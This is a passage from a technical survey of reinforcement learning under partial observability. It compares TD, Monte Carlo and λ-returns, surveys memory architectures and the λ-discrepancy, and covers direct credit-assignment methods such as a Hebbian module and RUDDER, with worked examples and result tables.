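In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) tested how much these trade-offs matter in deep networks. Their agents moved through a 3D maze and collected health kits, each worth a reward of 1. One agent learned by Monte Carlo from rewards over at most the next 32 steps and ignored any later ones. The others used Q-learning or A3C, an actor-critic method, with returns of up to 5 or 20 steps. All the agents used the same training framework and very similar networks.

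Q-learning did best with twenty-step returns and worse with the shorter and longer ones the researchers tried. They attribute the decline at long lengths to variance, which hides the small differences between action values that the agent uses to choose actions.

They then delayed the reward for picking up each kit. A delay of two steps lowered the scores of the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents by 8–12%, and those of the 5-step agents by 30–40%. With a delay of eight steps, the Monte Carlo and 20-step agents scored 30–70% lower than with no delay, and the 5-step agents could hardly survive an episode. With a delay of 32 steps, every agent failed.

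This test involves aliasing as well as delay. The agent received only the current image and a few measurements such as its health, and nothing in them showed that a reward was coming. A five-step return can't reach a reward eight steps later, and the estimate at its end can't reflect whether one is pending. The left-right calculation would predict the collapse of the 5-step agents, although the study didn't vary aliasing separately.

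The next table gives the agents' average health at the end of an episode in two other tests. In the first, the maze held 4 kits instead of 16. In the second, the episode ended as soon as the agent found a kit.

| Method | Few health kits | Episode ends at first kit |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, up to 32 steps | 56.3 | 43.3 |
| Q-learning, 20 steps | 55.3 | 75.9 |
| Q-learning, 5 steps | 48.9 | 74.3 |
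| A3C, 20 steps | 42.3 | 64.7 |
| A3C, 5 steps | 34.1 | 61.1 |

Monte Carlo learning kept up even with only two kits in the maze, when a human player needed an average of 44 steps to get from one to the next. Its poor result in the last column matters for the tree task, where the only reward also ends the episode. This implementation used a final reward in just one update per episode, a limitation that Monte Carlo learning from complete episodes doesn't have.

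Longer returns also worked better when the images were more complex. On simple grids, 5-step Q-learning beat both 20-step Q-learning and Monte Carlo, but Monte Carlo did best in a maze with 90 sets of wall textures. The researchers also trained networks on a shooting game, froze the layers that process images, and retrained the rest. Agents scored 31.8 and 35.2 with layers trained by Monte Carlo, compared with 18.0 and 19.9 with layers trained by 20-step Q-learning. Actual returns seem to be better targets for learning features from images. But each result averages only three runs, and the researchers used the best snapshot from each.

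### When a moderate λ hardly helps

In the left-right task, any λ above 0 eventually ranks the turns correctly. In a control problem that Gözel analysed, however, λ = 0.9 leaves almost all of the error.

The problem resembles holding a boat at a marker when the position is visible but the current is not. The agent sees its offset v and applies a push u, while a hidden variable z also pushes:

rate of change of v = z + u

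Random disturbances keep changing z, and the effect of each one fades over about 20 control steps. The cost rate is v² + u². A memoryless agent can only push back in proportion to the offset, and the constant of proportionality is its gain.

The ideal controller, which estimates z from past observations, has a cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless policy has a gain of 1.65 and a cost of 0.2196, 10.4% higher. The fixed point of one-step actor-critic learning has a gain of 24.8 and a cost of 0.2964, 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy.

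The critic estimates future cost as a quadratic function of v, which is the correct form, but it gets the curvature wrong. The curvature measures how steeply the expected cost rises with the offset. At the best memoryless policy, the true curvature is 1.11, but the critic's estimate is 16.7.

To see why, take an agent that already uses the best gain. Its control alone would shrink an offset by about 8% per step. But the boat is usually off its marker because the current is pushing it there, and the current lasts for a while. On average, the current replaces nearly all the motion that the control removes. Successive offsets therefore have a correlation r of about 0.996. One-step TD gives a curvature of

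c / (1 − βr²)

where c is the cost per step of a unit offset and β is the discount factor, here 0.9975. The critic applies the same slow decay again at every future step, as if v were the complete state. It charges an offset with about 90 steps' worth of cost, when the correct figure is 6.

The actor responds to these exaggerated costs by applying stronger control. Its expected update reaches zero only when the control cost balances the inflated curvature. At that point the agent cancels the current almost immediately, which keeps v close to zero, and nearly all of its cost comes from control effort. A critic that also observes z has its fixed point at the best gain.

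Gözel derived these fixed points for the average update and did not prove that learning always reaches them. But in six runs that started at the best gain, every agent moved away from it, and the gain had risen to about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

Longer returns remove the error, but most of the improvement comes within a narrow range of lengths. In this table, look-ahead means the average number of steps of observed cost in the λ-return.

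| λ | Look-ahead in steps | Cost at the fixed point | Excess over best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

The excess halves at λ = 0.9854, where the look-ahead is 59 steps, or about three times the memory of the hidden variable. When Gözel changed that memory and the control interval, the look-ahead needed to halve the excess stayed between 1.9 and 3.4 times the memory. This is a rule of thumb, but it explains why no single λ is safe. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6% in the original problem but only 3.9% when the hidden variable's memory is half as long.

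### Tests with PPO and stacked frames

Gözel also trained neural networks on this problem with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Some agents received only the current offset, and others received the last 32, which were enough to estimate the hidden push. Each setting had five runs of ten million steps.

At λ = 0.9, the median cost was 0.3175 without the earlier frames and 0.3165 with them. At λ = 0.99, the medians were 0.2338 and 0.2265. Raising λ lowered the cost far more than adding frames, which had almost no effect. No run did better than the best memoryless policy, although the agents with 32 frames had the information to do so.

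Memory may still help. An earlier implementation by Gözel, trained for four million steps, reached the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9 with stacked frames, though Gözel did not test recurrent networks. The two implementations differ in several details, and the cause of the discrepancy is unknown.

The agents at λ = 0.9 might also have failed because they had stopped exploring. Before testing this, Gözel wrote down the prediction that they would keep a good policy if the exploration noise was held constant. None of the five did, while four of five at λ = 0.99 succeeded. Varying the noise by a factor of 100 revealed no threshold either. In some failed runs, the gain rose and then collapsed towards zero, which the theory doesn't explain.

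The same mechanism applies to the driver at the crossing. Both critics rely on a later estimate that averages over hidden situations, and both improve when the return covers enough steps before using that estimate.

The rule about three memory times doesn't apply to the left-right task. In the control problem, the hidden current fades and its penalties arrive at every step, so the agent can observe most of its effect within a limited window. A wrong turn has a lasting effect that no reward reveals before the end, so a return that stops at W contains no information about the turn, even if it covers most of the corridor. The sharp improvement near λ = 0.985 is also specific to the control problem, since the gap in the left-right task grows smoothly as (γλ)^n.

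### Long horizons without hidden states

Most recent work on longer returns deals with delay alone. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared one-step and 64-step DQN on a "combination lock", a row of 256 to 4,096 distinct states. Each state has one correct action, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. As the row grew, one-step DQN's performance fell faster than 64-step DQN's. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, although the two had similar TD errors. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. Small TD errors therefore don't guarantee accurate values even when the agent sees the full state, because they add up from one estimate to the next.

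The same researchers trained agents on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion stored transitions. Longer returns substantially improved the results on many of the tasks, but the best length depends heavily on the data. In a giant maze that a simulated humanoid has to cross, Abraham and colleagues measured success rates of 0% for one-step TD, 38.4% for 4-step returns and 6.1% for 64-step returns. With a billion transitions from the same maze, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports 3% for one-step TD, 78% for multi-step TD and 79% for Monte Carlo.

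Abraham and colleagues' method uses 64-step runs without copying their poor actions. The best policy must earn at least as much, on average, as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. The method keeps the one-step target and adds a penalty whenever the estimates violate this inequality. It solved the maze 75.7% of the time. In the left-right task, the penalty from a recorded success should raise the value of the left turn but not the right, provided the run includes both the turn and the reward. Abraham and colleagues didn't test tasks of this kind. The method is less exact when outcomes depend on chance, because one lucky run can earn more than the best policy does on average.

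Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transitive RL* that an n-step return shortens the chain of estimates only by a factor of n. They instead split a route in two and combine the values of the halves. Jeon and Lee always split at the midpoint and train the short pieces before the long ones. With 64-step returns, a route of 2,048 steps then needs a chain of 5 estimates instead of 31. The order of updates matters a lot when estimates depend on each other. Jeon and Lee's method reached 93% in the humanoid maze, but only 18% when the long pieces were trained first.

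This solves the problem of distance but not aliasing. If the midpoint of the left-right route is a view of W, the same second half follows both turns, with the same value. The method also assumes that actions have predictable results, so it doesn't fit the tree task, where waits are random.

Cutting experience into short pieces can even create the problem. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) consider a left-right choice followed by a chain of look-alike steps in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner trains only on fixed-length windows from the middle of the chain. These windows are identical after either choice, so no learning rule could find the better choice, even with unlimited data. The result follows from leaving out the choice and the outcome, but training on cropped sequences is common. A longer window would fix the problem, as would observations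 that still showed which turn was taken.

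## Remembering past observations

An agent that remembers its turn can tell two identical roads apart. If its input in the left-right task is the current view plus one bit that records whether it went left, "W after left" and "W after right" are separate inputs with separate values.

TD now averages the targets for each road separately. With ten wait states and γ = 0.99, the estimate for W after left settles at 0.917 and the estimate for W after right at 0, so TD values the left turn at 0.908 and the right turn at 0. Their true values are 0.904 and 0. The left turn's value is slightly too high because the ten wait states on the left road still share one estimate, but this error doesn't affect which turn the agent chooses.

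The bit restores the lost information, but TD learning still takes time to carry the reward back. With α = 0.1 and equal numbers of left and right turns, the estimate for left reaches half its final level after about 32 episodes. If the memory also included a step count, all twenty wait states would be distinct and reaching half would take about 210 episodes. DQN's target network adds another delay. With 300 views of W on each road, the value of W after left takes about 52 refreshes to reach half its final level, even if the network fits its targets perfectly between refreshes.

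### What different memories can hold

The simplest memory is a stack of recent inputs. In the left-right task the stack has to include the agent's actions, because no image after the turn shows which way the agent went. If every wait lasts ten steps, a stack of four steps doesn't help one-step TD, because the later stacks are still the same on both roads and TD passes the same value back from them to the earlier ones.

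In the tree task, some waits are short enough to fit in the stack. The table shows what one-step TD learns on a tree with one decision and look-alike wait states, when the agent always reaches an end.

| Wait probability | Steps in the stack | Waits too long for the stack | Action gap under TD | True action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 4% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
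| 0.99 | 4 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 32 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.50 |

To fit 99% of the waits at a wait probability of 0.99, the stack would need 460 steps, or about 66,000 pixels.

A running average of past observations takes up much less space than a stack of them. At each step, the agent multiplies the old average by a fixed factor below 1 and adds the new observation. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) compared the two methods in a T-maze, where a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. The stack had to be as long as the corridor, and two running averages with different factors did better when the task required a long memory. The choice of factor still matters, because a sign's weight falls to 0.00003 after 100 steps with a factor of 0.9, but only to 0.37 with a factor of 0.99.

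A recurrent network learns to condense the past into a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new input. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer with gates that control what it keeps. The network saw one frame at a time and learned to play a version of Pong that blanked out each frame with probability 0.5, which made it a workable alternative to stacking ten frames.

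On nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent network did about as well as DQN overall. It scored 2,875 to DQN's 519 on Frostbite, but 3,269 to DQN's 6,923 on Beam Rider. None of the nine games required a long memory, since four frames were enough to reveal the state.

Hausknecht and Stone trained the LSTM on ten-step sequences of experience and reset its hidden state to zero before each one, which they note makes it harder to learn links that span more than ten steps. In the tree task with a wait probability of 0.9, 39% of waits last at least ten steps. Their network also received only images, so in the left-right task, a network like theirs could work out which turn it had preferred at the crossing, but not whether exploration had made it turn the other way.

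An attention network, or Transformer, keeps a fixed number of past inputs and learns which of them to use at each step. It can read an input from 300 steps ago as directly as the latest one, but it loses everything outside this context. A recurrent network has no fixed cutoff, but, as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes, everything it remembers has to fit into a hidden state of fixed size.

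### Can the history reveal the state?

Soltoggio and colleagues claim that an agent in the tree task can't work out the state from its history if the wait states show random images from a large set. Ladosz and colleagues make a similar claim and conclude that memory doesn't help when histories don't repeat. They calculate that an agent on the two-decision tree with a wait probability of 0.9 would see a history repeat only once in 250 million episodes.

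Histories almost never repeat. A typical complete run on this tree includes 30 views of wait states. If each view is one of 64 images, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sequences, even before the environment adds noise and rotation. A learner that treated each distinct history as a separate state would almost never have been in its current state before.

An agent can know where it is without seeing the same history again if it has a summary of its history that predicts the next reward and the next summary as well as the full history would. This summary is called a sufficient statistic, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that an optimal policy depends on the history only through such a statistic.

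In the tree task, the list of turns taken so far and the type of the current image are enough to identify every wait state, decision state and end. With two decisions there are seven possible lists: an empty one, two with one turn, and four with two turns. The time already spent waiting doesn't matter, because the chance of moving on is the same at every step.

The agent can keep this list whatever the wait images look like. Wait images and decision images come from separate sets, so the agent can add a turn to the list when it acts on a decision image and leave the list unchanged otherwise. It could also keep the list without looking at the images, because after the first step, turning anywhere except at a decision ends the episode. If the episode continues after a turn, that turn belongs on the list.

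The history therefore does reveal the state, and Soltoggio and colleagues nearly say this when they note that an agent could learn to identify the decision states and ignore all other observations. The difficulty is learning which observations to remember. Until a network has learned to ignore the wait images, each new sequence of them changes its hidden state in a different way. That could explain why the recurrent version of DQN did worse with longer waits, even though its history contained enough information.

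Several of the same researchers found networks that had developed a summary of this kind. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020), Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues evolved networks for a tree in which all wait states shared one image and all decision states shared another. The reward moved to a different endpoint during each agent's lifetime. Some networks evolved neurons that became active only at particular locations. Evolution selected networks by the total reward they collected, so no error signal had to travel back through the waits. But the wait images didn't vary, so the experiment doesn't show whether evolution could also find networks that ignore random wait images.

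### Why the summary is hard to learn

A recurrent network usually learns what to remember from the same errors that train its value estimates, which creates a circular problem. These errors can improve the memory of the turn only if the value estimates already depend on that memory, but the estimates can come to depend on it only if the hidden state already contains some trace of the turn.

Long waits make that trace fainter. A common recurrent layer, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, updates each number h in its hidden state by

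hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ

Here cₜ is the proposed new content, and the gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the old content that cₜ replaces. If the gate stays at 0.1 during the wait, this path preserves 35% of the trace after ten steps but only 0.003% after 100. The gradient that adjusts what the network stored at the turn shrinks by the same factor as it passes back through those steps. To preserve half the trace for 300 steps, the gate would have to stay at about 0.0023.

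Bootstrapping doesn't shorten this path at the start of training. Only the view just before the reward has a one-step target that differs between the two roads. Until the network's value estimates for the two roads differ at that view, all the earlier views have equal targets, so the first useful gradient has to travel back through the whole wait. If the target is the full return, the first view after the turn has a target of 0.914 on the left road and 0 on the right, so the gradient has to travel back only one step.

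Longer returns can therefore help an agent learn what to remember, as well as correcting the kind of value error that Gözel analysed.

### Memory length and credit-assignment length

A task can require a long memory without a long delay between an action and its reward, and vice versa. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines separate measures for memory length and reward delay.

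Memory length is the smallest number of recent observations, together with the actions between them, that works as well as the full history. Rewards, next observations, values and policies each have their own memory length. Ni and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal policy whose memory length is no greater than the reward memory length or the next-observation memory length, whichever is larger.

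Credit-assignment length is the number of steps over which the agent must add up rewards before the best action has a higher total than the others. A policy's credit-assignment length is the largest such number at any point the policy reaches, and a task's is the smallest among its optimal policies.

In the left-right task with ten wait states, the best policy needs only the current view, so its memory length is 1. The reward depends on a turn ten steps before the last view, so the rewards have a memory length of 11. The credit-assignment length is also 11. An agent could perform this task without memory, but one-step TD would need memory to learn it.

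Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes to separate these demands. In the Passive T-maze, the agent sees the goal's location at the start, walks down a corridor, and chooses between two ends. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor and a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit-assignment length is 1, because every mistake immediately lowers the reward. An agent without memory can earn at most 0.5 on average.

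In the Active T-maze, the agent starts one step to the right of the sign that shows the goal, so it has to go left to read the sign before walking right. That first step brings no reward until the end of the episode, so the credit-assignment length is now the whole episode too.

The researchers trained a version of DQN with either an LSTM or a Transformer, each given the full sequence of observations and actions. In the Passive T-maze, the Transformer solved every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where its average return fell below 0.5. In the Active T-maze, both networks failed at 250 steps. The Transformer did better than the LSTM at around 100 steps. Extra layers helped at around that length, but not at the longest ones.

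The Transformer could remember a sign for 250 steps, and its returns in the Active T-maze showed that it was reaching the junction, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. The circular problem may also have contributed. Reading the sign doesn't help until the agent has learned to use it at the junction. The agent sees the sign in every episode of the Passive T-maze, but in the Active T-maze it can practise using the sign only in episodes where it happens to go left first.

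The results were less clear with images. In one task the agent had to remember a colour, collect apples, and then go to the square of the same colour. At memory lengths above 120 steps, the Transformer was only slightly better than the LSTM, and both chose the correct square about a third of the time, as an agent without memory can. The final reward was small compared with the apple rewards, so the agents had little incentive to learn to remember the colour. On simulated robot tasks that required only a short memory, Transformers usually needed more data than LSTMs.

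Much of this difficulty would not show up in a short maze. The T-maze in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) has a corridor length of only ten.

### Detecting aliasing by comparing two value estimates

When states look alike, one-step TD and Monte Carlo learning settle on different values. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, use this difference to detect aliasing and to train a memory. The λ-discrepancy measures how far apart the action values are for two settings of λ:

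Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖

The double bars stand for an overall size, such as the root mean square over the observations and actions that the agent meets.

In the left-right task with equal numbers of turns, λ = 0 gives both turns a value of 0.454, while λ = 1 gives them 0.904 and 0. The two estimates differ by about 0.45 for each turn. With the remembered bit, λ = 0 gives 0.908 and 0, so the difference nearly disappears. An agent could therefore look for a memory that makes this difference small, without knowing the true states.

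Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation comes from only one state. They also proved that if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, almost all policies do. In a T-maze, the discrepancy grew as they made the observations more ambiguous.

Some aliased tasks have no discrepancy under any policy. In one example, the agent sees two colours in a row and then has to go up if they match and down if they don't. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every observation has an expected return of zero at any λ. Adding a random one-bit memory almost always breaks this symmetry and reveals a discrepancy.

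The researchers first tested the idea on small problems where they could calculate the discrepancy exactly. They adjusted a memory with a few states to reduce the discrepancy, and policies that used this memory then obtained more reward.

For larger problems, they added the discrepancy to PPO with a GRU. Two networks estimated values from the same hidden state using different settings of λ, and training penalised the difference between their estimates. They compared this agent with ordinary recurrent PPO and with PPO without memory on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a robot must find valuable rocks using unreliable sensors. Over 30 runs, the new agent learned faster and finished with higher scores on all four tasks. On the larger RockSample map, the other agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved.

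The benefit probably came from the penalty itself, because the researchers also tuned agents with two value networks but no penalty, and none of these performed best. The best settings of λ were close to 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

However, the method can misclassify slow learning as aliasing, because the theorems apply only to estimates that have converged. After 50 episodes on the chain of distinct states with α = 0.1, the state ten steps from the reward has a TD estimate of about 0.02 and a Monte Carlo estimate of 0.99. This discrepancy comes entirely from delay and would disappear with more training.

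The larger version also compares state values rather than action values, which can hide the problem in the left-right task. Without discounting, both TD and Monte Carlo learning give D and W a state value equal to the share of left turns. The two value networks would therefore agree, even though the TD and Monte Carlo action values for the turns differ. The networks could disagree only if the hidden state already contained some information about the turn. Allen and colleagues didn't test such a task, so it is unclear how much the penalty would help there.

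### How much of the memory has to be learned?

A network can retain information even if its memory is never trained. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze recurrent layers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. In one test, the agent saw a single bit, waited through a series of blank observations, and then had to report the bit. They also tested the LRU (linear recurrent unit), a simpler recurrent layer whose old contents fade at fixed rates. The table gives the longest delays at which each network was always correct.

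| Recurrent layer | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 128 steps | 128 steps |
| LRU | 512 steps | 256 steps |

A random GRU can retain past observations better than the earlier gate calculation suggests, because some of its hidden-state values can settle at different levels depending on where they started, and these differences don't fade.

Across 18 other tasks, the agent averaged 0.464 with the frozen LRU and 0.458 with the trained LRU. The frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. Training the layers that combine the memory's outputs raised the frozen LRU's score from 0.392 to 0.464.

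These results suggest that learning to use a memory can matter more than learning to store things in it. But blank observations make storage easy, since no new input interferes with the stored bit. In the tree task, a random network would mix the turns with dozens of random images. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier agents with frozen networks that failed at counting tasks. An agent in the tree task has to keep a similar count when all the decision states share one image.

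Hand-made memories can be surprisingly competitive with learned ones. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) introduced a grid world where an agent collects mushrooms but sees only the squares around it. The first test had valuable mushrooms that grew back slowly on one side of a gap and less valuable ones that grew back quickly on the other. With a wide view, DQN crossed the gap whenever the valuable mushrooms had returned. With a view 7 squares wide, it stayed almost entirely on the side with the less valuable mushrooms, and with 3 or 5 squares it mostly wandered about.

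In a second test, the values of the mushrooms changed on a hidden schedule, and the two sides looked the same within the agent's view. Many researchers would attribute the resulting poor scores to a loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn. Tang and colleagues compared several remedies for this with memory. Adding a running average of recent rewards to DQN's input worked as well as the best of these remedies. A recurrent DQN did better than plain DQN but worse than the version with the running average.

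The running average contains much of what the agent needs, because a run of bad rewards shows that the values have changed. The recurrent DQN had to learn a similar summary. The best learner overall was a recurrent version of PPO, which scored nearly as well as a search program that was given the location and value of every mushroom. PPO's score fell when the researchers stopped its training halfway through, so it still depended on relearning after each change.

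The advantage of recurrence disappeared in a harder test with four regions and an endless supply of new mushroom species. Every 100 steps, a 10-step signal showed which region was best, and the agent had to remember it. After 10 million steps, recurrent PPO was no better than PPO with a running average of rewards, and neither beat a simple search for nearby mushrooms that was given their current values. Rewards are frequent in all these tests, so the results show that learning a useful memory is hard even without a long wait for the reward.

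An agent can also train its memory on something other than value. In *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a summary to match the rewards and transitions that the agent observes, while a second component removes noise from the observations. On six simulated robot tasks, this raised returns by at least 14.18% over the other methods they tested.

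This kind of training could help in the tree task if each decision has its own image. The first turn then determines which decision image comes next, so a network that learns to predict its observations has to remember that turn. In the left-right task, the turn affects only the final reward, so predicting the next observation would not teach the network to remember it.

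## Crediting earlier actions directly from the reward

A memory gives TD learning better inputs, but the reward still travels back through a chain of estimates. A learner can avoid the chain by connecting the reward directly to the earlier action. Using the full observed return does this crudely, because each action gets credit for every later reward, whether or not it contributed to that reward. More selective methods try to identify the action that led to the reward.

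### The Hebbian module

In Hebbian learning, an idea from neuroscience, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Ladosz and colleagues used a version in which a reward signal controls the change in strength. Their module is a single layer of weights beside DQN's last layer. It receives the same 16 features as that layer and has one output per action, for a total of 48 weights.

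1. It subtracts each feature's running average, which leaves xᵢ, the amount by which feature i differs from usual.
2. It multiplies each feature at one step by each output at the next, xᵢ(t − 1) · yⱼ(t). The lag puts the cause before its effect.
3. It ranks these products and sets Θᵢⱼ to 1 for the top θ%, to −1 for the bottom θ%, and to 0 for all the others.
4. It updates a decaying trace E for each weight: dE/dt = −E/τ + Θ.
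5. It changes each weight by the raw reward plus a small baseline b, multiplied by the trace: Δw = (r + b)E.
6. It clips every weight to the range from −1 to 1.

To choose an action, the module computes the weighted sum Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ for each action, outputs 1 for the action with the largest sum and 0 for the rest, and adds these outputs to DQN's action values.

The negative traces also help. If a feature was unusually low when the agent turned left and a reward followed, the weight from that feature to "left" becomes more negative. The next time the feature is low, the product of the negative input and the negative weight is positive, which again favours left.

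The formula uses the module's own output, which differs from the agent's action when the agent explores or when DQN's values outweigh the module's preference, but Ladosz and colleagues describe the traces as coming from the action taken. The traces would have to come from that action, because otherwise a lucky exploratory turn would credit the turn the agent didn't take.

### One reward carried across a wait

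This example uses the left-right task with ten wait states and no discounting. The illustrative values are τ = 20 steps, so a trace shrinks by 5% per step, and a baseline of b = −0.01. The baseline has to be negative for unrewarded steps to weaken the weights that have traces, as the researchers describe. The table tracks the weight that connects a feature of the decision image to the left turn.

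| Moment | Trace | r + b | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at D | 1.000 | −0.01 | −0.010 |
| Fifth wait | 0.774 | −0.01 | −0.008 |
| Ninth wait | 0.630 | −0.01 | −0.006 |
| Tenth wait, with the reward | 0.599 | 0.99 | +0.593 |

The weight gains 0.51 over the whole episode. A right turn brings no reward, and the corresponding weight loses 0.09. One success therefore produces a difference of about 0.6. A Monte Carlo learner with a step size of 0.1 would need nine successes to produce the same difference. But a single lucky reward also moves a weight by a quarter of its full range.

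This calculation doesn't use the value of W, which is the main reason wait states interfere less. Wait states still leave traces. If every wait adds 1 to the trace between the wait features and the wait action, that trace has reached 8.0 when the reward arrives, thirteen times the turn's trace. But it belongs to different weights, clipping limits its effect, and waiting was correct anyway. Subtracting the running average should also weaken the features during a long wait, since the average moves toward them. This helps less if the module ranks only the products of the current step, because some of them will always be in the top θ%, however small they all are.

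This separation requires DQN's features to differ between wait images and decision images. If both kinds of image activated the same features, a reward would also strengthen waiting at decision images.

### Where the module breaks down

The turn's trace decays exponentially, as an ordinary eligibility trace does. With the settings above, a successful turn gains no weight overall if the wait lasts 35 steps or more, because by then the baseline has removed more weight than the reward restores. Slower decay doesn't solve this unless the baseline also shrinks. At τ = 100, the baseline removes 0.63 from the correct turn's weight during a hundred-step wait, and the reward restores only 0.36. The best combination of decay and baseline depends on the delay, which the designer may not know.

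The margin is smaller when the reward depends on two decisions. Suppose ten waits follow each turn and the agent still picks the second turn at random. A correct first turn gains 0.20 in the half of episodes that end in a reward and loses 0.14 in the other half, for an average gain of about 0.03. A wrong first turn always loses 0.14. The module can still learn the difference, but a few unlucky episodes in a row could temporarily reverse its preference.

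Without any reward, the module can only weaken the agent's preferences for the actions it has been taking. Ladosz and colleagues expect this to produce exploration, since noise determines the agent's actions once its preferences are weak. But random actions rarely get an agent through a corridor where every wrong action ends the episode. They also acknowledge that the module adds settings to tune, including θ, τ and b.

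The altered loss may help with rare rewards for a reason unrelated to traces. DQN's target now includes the module's output, which is always 1 for one of the actions. While DQN's own values are still close to zero, a step that continues the episode therefore has a target of about 0.99, and a step into the fail state has a target of 0. This effectively gives DQN a bonus for surviving, so it could learn to wait in corridors and turn at decisions before it ever finds the reward.

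This bonus can be much larger than the reward. In the left-right task with γ = 0.99 and equal numbers of turns, W has a value of 0.46 under the ordinary loss, but 8.6 under the altered loss if the module recommends waiting there. The bonus could explain some of the Hebbian agent's lead on the tree with the rarest rewards. A plain DQN with the same bonus for each surviving step would be a useful control.

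Ladosz and colleagues note that their weight updates resemble those of REINFORCE, which did worse in the harder tests. They attribute the difference in performance to the lag between features and outputs and to the selection of extreme products. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require tests without each of these parts.

### RUDDER: rewards from changes in a prediction

The Hebbian module credits an action according to how long ago it happened. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested on the artificial tasks described earlier, learns which steps deserve credit. At every step, an LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode from the sequence of observations and actions. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. A final correction makes the new rewards add up to the return the agent received.

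The table gives a worked example for a left-right task with two wait states and a fairly good but imperfect predictor. The prediction starts at 0.

| Step | Prediction after left | New reward | Prediction after right | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First wait | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second wait | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Correction | 1 (actual return) | 0.1 | 0 (actual return) | −0.1 |
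| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

One-step TD can now learn which way to turn, because the reward no longer has to pass back through the look-alike views. Without discounting, its targets are 0.8 + V(W) for left and 0.2 + V(W) for right, so the action gap is 0.6 whatever V(W) is.

Since each episode keeps its total, every policy has the same expected return as before and the best policies remain the best. This holds even for a poor redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. They proved that this is equivalent to

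E[new reward at step t] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where the expectation is for a given pair of successive states and actions, and Q is the action value in the original task under the current policy. In the example, the optimal rewards are 1, 0, 0 after a left turn and 0, 0, 0 after a right turn. A learner with such rewards has only to average what it receives immediately. The proof assumes true states, no discounting and a single reward at the end.

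RUDDER moves the memory problem from the agent to the predictor, which has to remember the turn. The last view before the reward is W on either road, so a network that had forgotten the turn could predict only the average, 0.5. Suppose it predicts 1 right after a left turn and then forgets. The prediction falls to 0.5, and the agent receives −0.5 for a harmless wait, which the correction offsets only at the end.

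The problem is easier there, however, because the predictor learns from finished episodes. Its training loss includes its prediction error at every step, weighted a tenth as much as the final error, so it has a target of 1 or 0 while the turn is still in its input.

A network can also get the final prediction right and still credit the wrong step. If the agent picks up a key early on and the screen shows the key from then on, the network can predict the return from the last frame alone, without detecting the pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To counter it, they give the LSTM the differences between successive states, in which the key appears only when the agent picks it up.

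### RUDDER on Atari

The Atari tests are mainly of historical interest now. They compared a 2018 version of PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games, using three random seeds and 200 million frames per game. With RUDDER, PPO's final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. Tossing a coin for each game would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

The researchers expected the benefit to appear in games with delayed rewards, such as Bowling, Seaquest, Solaris and Venture. The table gives final scores for those four games and three others.

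| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |

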